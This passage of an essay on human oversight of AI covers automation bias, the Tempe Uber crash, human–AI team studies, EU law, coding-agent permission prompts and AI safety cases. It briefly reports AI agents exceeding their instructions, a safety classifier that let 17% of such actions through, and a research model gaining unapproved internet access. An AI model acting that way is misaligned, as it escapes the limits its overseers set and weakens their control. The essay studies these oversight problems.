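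This supports building in core knowledge, which helped here at almost no cost. Large commercial models had passed 50% on the same version by the end of 2025, but they cost dollars per puzzle. Sutton would expect the price gap to shrink and the score gap to remain. The experiment also favours AlexNot because the puzzle designers had announced which concepts they would use, which doesn't happen in the real world.

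### GPT-6 Astra's symbolic notes

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but early AI scores were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous.

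On 3 September ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

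Astra's notes, written in a shorthand it had invented for each game, attracted the most attention. One entry, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction. Other entries list the controls or a sequence of changes to make. ARC Prize describes the notes as a symbolic model of the game. They resemble the "cognitive models" in Marcus's 2020 programme, which were to record where things are and what has changed.

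Marcus was still asking for core knowledge and world models in 2025, in an article that Simanaitis (2025) quotes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the same day as the results, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and manipulated symbolic world models. He had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, often facing hostility.

The notes support Marcus's view that explicit models of a situation are useful, but not his view that programmers must supply them, since Astra worked out each game's objects and rules by playing and devised the notation itself. In his formula's terms, it seems to have got from *e* what he expected to come largely from *r* and *k*. Some innate structure could have played a part, since OpenAI, as he complains, has not explained how the model works. But no one has pointed to any hand-built knowledge of objects or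 causes in it.

The notes may also matter less than they appear to. Astra depended on them in the standard harness, where it scored 62.7%. When it could keep its hidden reasoning, it scored nearly perfectly, and it reached 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that hidden reasoning, so whether it contains anything like the shorthand is unknown.

Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize agrees that its games are narrow. Their rules never change and involve no chance, so a model that has worked out a game can rely on what it knows. A waiter at a party, by contrast, has to cope with guests who move and glasses that break in new ways, and has no score to go by.

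## Keeping a person in charge of the decision

Broussard did not expect machines to acquire common sense, whether from programmers or from data, so she wanted people to handle the unusual situations that machines could not. According to Aggarwal's summary of her view, human judgement remains essential for these edge cases. The human-in-the-loop systems Broussard described to The Verge would make people better drivers instead of replacing them.

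### Broussard's reporting software

She had already built a system of this kind for her own work, while investigating whether Philadelphia's public schools had the textbooks their pupils needed for the state's standardised tests. In American Journalism Review, Broussard (2014) described the program, which she called the Story Discovery Engine. It borrows from the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules collected from specialists, and it works roughly like this:

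1. Broussard writes rules for what should be the case, drawn from laws and policies. For example, a school should have enough copies of the books that match the tests.
2. The program compares the rules with what is the case according to the district's inventory.
3. It draws a picture of each school in which any shortfall stands out.
4. A reporter looks at the pictures, picks something odd and goes to find out what happened.

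The designers of expert systems had hoped that the program would reach the conclusion itself. Broussard (2025) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI*, that she dropped this aim because in journalism it is enough to make the data visible and leave the conclusion to the reporter. She later built a second version, Bailiwick, for stories about campaign finance, and by January 2017 it held 94.2 million records. When she presented it at a conference, the editor of a travel site opened it and assigned a story about politicians' travel expenses before she finished taking questions.

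The arrangement suits reporting because a false lead takes little time to rule out. Heath notes that school records were often out of date and that new books sat unopened in closets, so the program could show a shortage that did not exist. A reporter who visits the school finds the books and has lost an afternoon. She would have checked anyway, since reporters do not publish a claim based on a database alone. Shortages that the program misses are harder to catch, because nothing prompts her to visit a school that it shows as well supplied.

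Most of the systems that worried the critics give a person a proposed answer, such as a risk score for a judge or a marked scan for a radiologist. The person often has little time to investigate it.

### Fry's partnership

Hannah Fry also wanted people and machines to work together, but she had less faith in people. In an essay for the software company Qlik, she described a hospital that gave two patients the same barcoded wristband, so a diabetic man's blood sugar reading went into the notes of a man with pneumonia. An intern began to order a dose of insulin that would probably have killed him. A more senior doctor noticed that the patient had no history or symptoms of diabetes, and repeated the test.

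Fry then tells a story that supports the opposite view. As a young man in the Israeli army, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman watched recruits perform a group exercise and predicted which would make good commanders. His predictions turned out to be worthless, and a questionnaire he devised to replace them worked much better. Fry concludes that giving people the final say over an automated process "will likely lead to more errors, not less".

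Fry's solution was to design the system around human weaknesses. In Nautilus' *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, an interview about *Hello World*, she described two kinds of driverless car. In one, the computer drives and a person takes over in an emergency, which requires the person to pay attention for hours and then do something difficult without warning. In the other, the person drives and the computer steps in just before a crash. Fry preferred the second design because a computer can monitor in the background indefinitely. She also wanted machines to display their uncertainty, as IBM's Watson did on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by showing its three best answers with a confidence rating for each. Finally, she wanted people to have a means of redress when an algorithm gets their case wrong.

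### Four jobs for a person

"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean several different jobs, and they make different demands:

| The person's job | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | A radiologist reads a scan that software has marked | An independent opinion |
| Approving each action | A programmer confirms a coding agent's commands | Reading the hundredth request as carefully as the first |
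| Monitoring and intervening | A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car | Long attention to very little, then action within seconds |
| Hearing appeals | An official reviews a refused loan or benefit | Time, the full file and authority to change the result |

Broussard's reporter has the easiest version of the first job. Appeals are the least tiring for the official, who sees only cases that somebody has already questioned. But they catch only errors that hurt a person who notices and complains, so they miss loans that the bank should have refused.

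In the other three jobs, the person has to notice the mistake unprompted. Broussard's remedy therefore depends on how often people inclined to trust a machine still catch its errors. Psychologists and engineers had studied this for decades before the critics wrote.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

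Bainbridge gives several reasons why people do this badly. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost much of their skill by the time the process behaves strangely and they have to take over. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

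Bainbridge's last reason is that if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than people, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. She calls this "an impossible task".

These effects can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose an older machine gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and a person checking them catches 80% of the errors. A newer machine gets only 100 of 10,000 wrong, but the checker has grown used to it being right and catches only 20%. In both cases, the checker also overturns 1% of the correct decisions.

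| | Older machine | Newer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the checker misses | 100 | 80 |
| Correct decisions the checker overturns | 95 | 99 |
| Total errors with a checker | 195 | 179 |

The newer machine makes a fifth as many errors as the older one, but the machine and checker together make only 8% fewer. The checker cut the older machine's errors from 500 to 195, but it raises the newer machine's from 100 to 179. The size of that increase depends on how far the checker's attention falls. If the checker had kept catching 80% of the machine's errors, the total would have been 119, still slightly more than the newer machine makes alone.

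### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

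The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take control. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

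The technical diagnosis closely fits the software's failure, which a person could have corrected. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But the operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she spent nearly a third of her last trip looking down. Investigators called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. They cited research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when it seldom fails.

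Uber had made her job harder about five months earlier by removing the second operator from its test cars. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The car also had the design that Fry preferred, a Volvo system that watches for pedestrians while a person drives and brakes if the driver doesn't. Uber switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of the crash with its system on and the driver doing nothing. The car missed the pedestrian in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy.

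When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds, and left Volvo's automatic braking on. These changes are all designed for an operator whose attention will lapse, as Bainbridge had advised 35 years earlier. A single crash cannot show how often operators fail, though, and streaming a show for a whole trip, as the operator in that crash did, is worse than ordinary inattention.

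### Are two heads better than one?

According to Heath, Broussard's book claims that people and computers working together are more effective than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested that claim in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

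Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores; 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same software accuracy:

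| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the software's. On this view, people who cannot spot a fake review also cannot tell when the software has misjudged one, so they overrule it in the wrong places. On average, neither showing people the AI's confidence, as Fry had recommended, nor explaining its answers made a significant difference.

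The group's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that newer AI has not changed the pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the pair again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). As AI improves, a person's involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks.

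*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the original loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the experiments may have contributed to the loss, since people need experience and feedback to learn when a machine is reliable. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a person who does slightly worse on 9,999 ordinary cases but prevents one death may be worth having.

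That last defence is close to Broussard's, since she wanted people to handle the edge cases. Han Liu and colleagues tested something like it in 2021, using examples unlike those the AI had trained on. *Confirmation bias* reports that the human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on any of three tasks. A person may still help in cases like Fry's hospital, where the doctor had information about her patient that the computer lacked, but someone looking at the same data as the machine seems to have much less to add.

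### What happens to doctors

Medicine offers the most direct evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each scan, and after a run of correct suggestions, the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Expertise gave only partial protection. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while accuracy among inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm to patients, because clinics would soon stop using software that made so many errors.

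Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors diagnose cases with advice from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Those given error-free advice averaged 85%, while those given deliberate errors in half of their cases averaged 73%.

Some evidence also supports Bainbridge's point about fading skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after, a difference of about one patient in seventeen. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random,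 so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Randomised trials had already found that such software helps doctors find more adenomas while it is on. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas with the AI while its doctors become less able to notice what it misses.

### Where the combination worked

Breast screening has also produced the best evidence for combining people and machines. In most of Europe, two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software first scored each scan for risk. Two radiologists then read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

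Results published in 2025 showed that the new procedure found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0, with 44% fewer readings. A screening programme can raise its count by finding harmless cancers, so the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, which are often ones that the radiologists missed, is more important. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed that this rate was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per thousand compared with 1.76. The trial was designed to show only that the new procedure was no worse.

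Radiologists in Germany tried an arrangement closer to Fry's. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal and the software found it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) reported that, among roughly 260,000 women, these alerts led to 204 diagnoses of cancers that a radiologist had at first missed. The overall comparison with ordinary screening is less reliable than the Swedish one because the radiologists chose when to use the software.

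Neither study tested the software without a radiologist, so they do not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that AI helps people. The two studies add evidence from ordinary clinics that the division of work matters. In Sweden the software directed radiologists' attention, and in Germany it checked their work. Neither arrangement had a person watching a machine for rare mistakes.

### Green and Elish on rules that require a human

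Ben Green argued in 2022 that laws requiring people to supervise machines may do harm if people often cannot do so. He had examined 41 government policies that call for human oversight of algorithms. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), he concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can legitimise flawed systems while giving a false sense of security. For example, an agency can defend using a doubtful risk score by saying that a judge makes the final decision.

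Green's doubts partly came from his own experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, using the defendant's details and sometimes an algorithm's estimate. People who saw the algorithm's estimate still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were more likely to raise their own estimate in response to it when the defendant was Black. Adding a human therefore introduced a bias beyond any the algorithm had. But the participants were online workers, and judges might behave differently.

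In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. After an accident, she argued, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

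The Tempe crash fits her description well. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a specialist in human error, finds this choice of probable cause inexplicable, since the investigators had described a loss of vigilance as inevitable. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In the NTSB's defence, its reports do not assign legal blame, and all of its recommendations went to Uber, regulators and the state of Arizona.

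Elish's argument means that an employer can satisfy a demand for "human oversight" by hiring someone to be responsible for failures that the job makes hard to prevent. Operators can still be at fault, and this one had broken a company rule against using phones.

### Making the job possible

Defenders of human oversight mostly accept this evidence and reply that employers have set the job up badly. The most detailed list of repairs is by Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. (Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, is not the critic Melanie Mitchell.) They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires, and they propose, among other things:

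- asking people to record their own view before they see the machine's
- grouping related actions so that a person can review them together
- planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them
- rotating staff and having them regularly do the task without AI
- keeping anyone who profits from an approval from giving it

The first of these directly counters automation bias, but it takes time that the software's buyer usually hoped to save. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues also concede that people may dislike interfaces that make them think harder.

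Bainbridge warned that planting errors to raise a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and telling the screener straight afterwards that they were planted, which tests the screener without discrediting the scanner. The same method could measure what share of errors the checker catches in the made-up example, a figure most organisations do not know.

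Another approach is to have people review only some of the cases. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that AI predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. They concluded that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a person, and seldom to a person with AI assistance. Radiologists would then read the cases in which they are likely to do better than the AI, which is where Vaccaro and colleagues found gains. But this requires the software to identify the cases that are difficult for it, and the critics expected it to give wrong answers with high confidence when a case was unfamiliar.

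Ben Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as the agency intends. That means testing the person and the machine together. A company could have done this in Tempe with recordings it already had.

### Human oversight in European law

The EU had adopted this remedy before most of the critics published. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A similar provision had been in the EU's data protection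 directive since 1995.

The weak point was the word "solely", since a company might avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. Regulators said early on that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score, even if a person formally makes the final decision. Britain has since moved the other way. A 2025 law allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, so a person may become involved only on appeal.

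Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The law improves on the policies Ben Green surveyed by mentioning automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment might have been aware of it too. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether they realistically can. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the legal scholar Melanie Fink has applied Green's argument to Article 14. The law's effect will depend largely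 on whether regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch errors or accept a stop button and a training certificate.

### Approval prompts

The most widespread human-in-the-loop system of 2026 is probably the permission prompt in coding agents such as Claude Code. The prompt lets a user block a destructive action, but one careless "yes" can delete a database. Users must review a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless, which recreates the conditions Bainbridge described.

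Anthropic reported in March 2026, in *Claude Code auto mode*, that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the figure does not prove that users have stopped reading them. The share of harmful requests that users refuse would be a better measure, but Anthropic did not give it. The company did describe the result as "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes the related point that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details.

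Users' role has been changing in response, from approving each action to monitoring and intervening. Another Anthropic study from early 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The more frequent interruptions suggest that they were still paying attention, though the study could not show how many problems they missed.

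Auto mode, which Anthropic announced in March, replaces many of the prompts with Claude Code's safety classifier. In the company's tests, the classifier let through 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. We don't know whether a tired programmer would do better or worse. The solution fits Bainbridge's view that a machine had to watch for rare faults, though she also asked who would notice when the alarm itself stopped working.

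### A new reason for human control

Late in 2026, governments and companies were calling for human control more loudly than the critics had. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the company's draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Its models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office).

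Burnham's reason was that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Broussard wanted a person in the loop because she thought computers would never be capable enough to do without one. The newer calls come from a fear that computers will become too capable to stop, which Broussard and Domingos had dismissed.

The new reason for keeping a person in charge changes the person's role from improving the machine's decisions to being able to stop it. Vaccaro and colleagues' evidence suggests that a person who is worse than the machine at a task will usually make its decisions less accurate, so accuracy is a poor argument for keeping people in charge of very capable systems. A person does not need to be better than a machine at its task to have the power to stop it. But someone still has to decide when to stop it, and a person who cannot follow what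 the machine is doing is in the same position as Bainbridge's operator.

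## Engineering standards and regulation by sector

In the Tempe crash, the operator was looking at her phone, but Uber's software also discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Marcus and Davis wanted AI developers to meet the standards of older branches of engineering. When InfoQ asked them in 2019 how to make AI safe and trustworthy, they began with good engineering practice, the kind that keeps bridges from collapsing and toasters from catching fire.

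Unlike built-in common sense, this remedy doesn't depend on a breakthrough. A builder who can't get perfect steel can still build a safe bridge by using extra steel. Perhaps an engineer could similarly build a safe machine around a network that is sometimes wrong.

### Bridges, toasters and networks

An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 20 tonnes might design it to carry 60. This safety margin works because a load is a single number, and a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40. The inputs to a neural network have no such scale. Marcus and Davis gave the example of a program that learns to read black text on white and then does badly with white text on black, even though a person would not find it much harder to read. Some changes that confuse a network are too small for people to see. A developer therefore can't test a network on hard cases and assume that it will handle the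 easy ones.

Redundancy means fitting a second part in case the first fails. If each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But if the second sensor misses half of the people the first one misses, both will miss one in two thousand. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) that 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Neural networks trained on similar data also share mistakes, and an image designed to fool one will often fool another.

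A fail-safe puts a machine into a safe state when something breaks. On a train with air brakes, a leak makes the brakes come on. The machine needs a way to detect the failure and a safe state to go to. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag produces an ordinary-looking output, so nothing triggers the fail-safe. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a car that stopped abruptly whenever its software was uncertain would cause crashes on a motorway.

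Stress testing is meant to find failures before customers do, but rare failures take a very long time to find. If a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is about

$$e^{-pn}$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. In general, showing with that confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* deaths per mile takes about 3/*p* miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Strictly, every software update would restart the count, and miles driven in Arizona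 are weak evidence of safety in Boston snow.

The last practice, verification, replaces testing with proof that a program meets its specification. Researchers have done this for some small networks, including an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid each other, which Guy Katz and colleagues checked in 2017. The system's inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so the researchers could write requirements in those terms, for instance about what the network should advise when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved that the network met some requirements and found inputs for which it violated others. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for recognising pedestrians, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network on examples instead.

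All five practices are still useful for the ordinary parts of an AI product. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic braking on, and kept a record of where an object had been, without a theory of how pedestrians behave. But Marcus and Davis argued that the network itself fails unpredictably on unfamiliar cases, and the practices that make steel reliable mostly assume that engineers know how it fails.

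### Standards for machines that learn

The car industry ran into this difficulty early. Its main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as broken wires and software that departs from its design. Uber's software had followed its design, but the design was inadequate. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that appeared in 2020, goes about it differently. It asks the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case for a driverless car might look like this:

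1. The claim is that the car will not hit a person who crosses the road away from a crosswalk.
2. The argument is that the car detects the person in time, predicts their path and brakes.
3. The evidence includes track tests, simulations and records from the road for each of those steps.
4. An assessor looks for gaps, such as what happens to the predicted path if the software changes its mind about what the object is.

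The fourth step might have exposed the flaw in Uber's software, but only if someone had thought to ask the right question. UL 4600 contains long lists of such questions. It does not set a pass mark or an acceptable number of deaths per million miles, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

In January 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, published a more general framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank with a loan-scoring model would appoint someone responsible for it, list the people it could harm, measure how often it wrongly refuses them, and fix or withdraw it if that rate is too high. NIST lets the bank decide what rate is too high. An organisation could follow the framework closely and still release a poor product, but it would then find it harder to claim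 that it hadn't known about the problems.

The AI laboratories have begun to borrow from this tradition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. On 28 September 2026 the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It came out during an eleven-day pause in training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, which the company had ordered after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges each time the models improve.

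In November the company described the controls it was already using. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These controls are traditional fail-safes for a component that nobody can verify.

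OpenAI writes its own safety documentation and also decides whether it is good enough. Experience elsewhere suggests that this is risky. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the document full of errors, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The safety case also had an independent adviser, so outside review helps only if the reviewer is willing to reject the document.

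### Four proposals about who should make the rules

Marcus and Davis asked only for "appropriate regulation". Others in the second half of the 2010s made more specific proposals, but they disagreed about whether AI should have its own regulator.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016 by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), argued that regulating AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much between uses such as driving and lending. The panel of seventeen specialists recommended that governments hire more people who understand AI, and it expected different industries to need different rules.

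Oren Etzioni, a member of that panel, proposed three rules in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times essay of September 2017. An AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, so that "my AI did it" is no excuse. It should disclose that it is not human, and it should not keep or pass on confidential information without permission from the source. He wanted regulators to deal with applications and leave research alone, partly because he feared that restrictions would let China take the lead.

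In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a single expert agency to regulate algorithms. He compared complex algorithms to drugs. Nobody can predict all of a drug's effects from its formula, and a patient who falls ill often can't prove that the drug was the cause. Lawsuits therefore work badly, so the United States requires trials before a drug is sold. Tutt's agency would sort algorithms by how predictable they are, set testing and disclosure standards for most of them, and require advance approval only for the most opaque and dangerous. Fry proposed a similar approach.

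In its 2018 report, the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, asked governments to give existing agencies more power to audit and monitor AI in their own fields. It argued against a national AI safety body, saying that such a body would lack the detailed knowledge of health, education or criminal justice needed to write good rules.

AI100 and AI Now both preferred regulation by sector, but for different reasons. AI100's panel worried about rules that would hold back useful work, whereas AI Now thought the sector agencies were too weak. Tutt and AI Now disagreed about whether expertise in machine learning or in the sector is scarcer. If a hospital's software fails, an agency full of computer scientists will sooner spot a cause that is general to machine learning, while a health agency will sooner spot that the hospital records blood tests in an unusual order. In the United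 States, a sector agency has reviewed medical AI products for long enough to test regulation by sector.

### What the FDA checks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Scrutiny increases with risk, and the riskiest devices need clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a process called De Novo. Most AI devices use an easier third process, 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes, and the makers of later stroke programs could then cite it as the existing device.

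One of the strongest early cases was IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, against targets agreed beforehand. The program had to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The targets specified what the program had to achieve, in which patients and by what measure, without defining a damaged retina in pixels. Regulation by use makes such targets possible, because a device with one purpose can be tested on how well it serves that purpose.

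Learning systems are also difficult to regulate because developers can retrain them after approval. For years the FDA mostly authorised "locked" models, which stayed the same, and significant changes needed a new review. In December 2022 Congress allowed companies to submit a "predetermined change control plan". A company that wants to retrain its chest X-ray program as hospitals buy new scanners, for example, would use the plan to describe the changes, the tests each new version must pass and what it will do if a version fails. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another review. This seems a sensible way to adapt engineering practice to software that, unlike a bridge, keeps changing.

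By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. The evidence for them was often thinner than for IDx-DR. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 126 had only retrospective studies, in which the developer ran the software on old records. For 93, the public documents mentioned no evaluation at more than one site. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 43% of them. Only 22 of the 521 had been tested in a randomised trial.

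These studies rely on what the companies and the FDA have published, and the agency sees more than that. Old records may also be good enough to test software that measures the size of a heart chamber. But if networks fail outside their training distribution, the critics would have told a regulator to distrust a test done at only one hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used model for predicting sepsis reached patients without any FDA review, and its record shows what even a modest outside check might have found. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that kills quickly if doctors miss it. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and sold it to hospitals. The model calculates each patient's risk every fifteen minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

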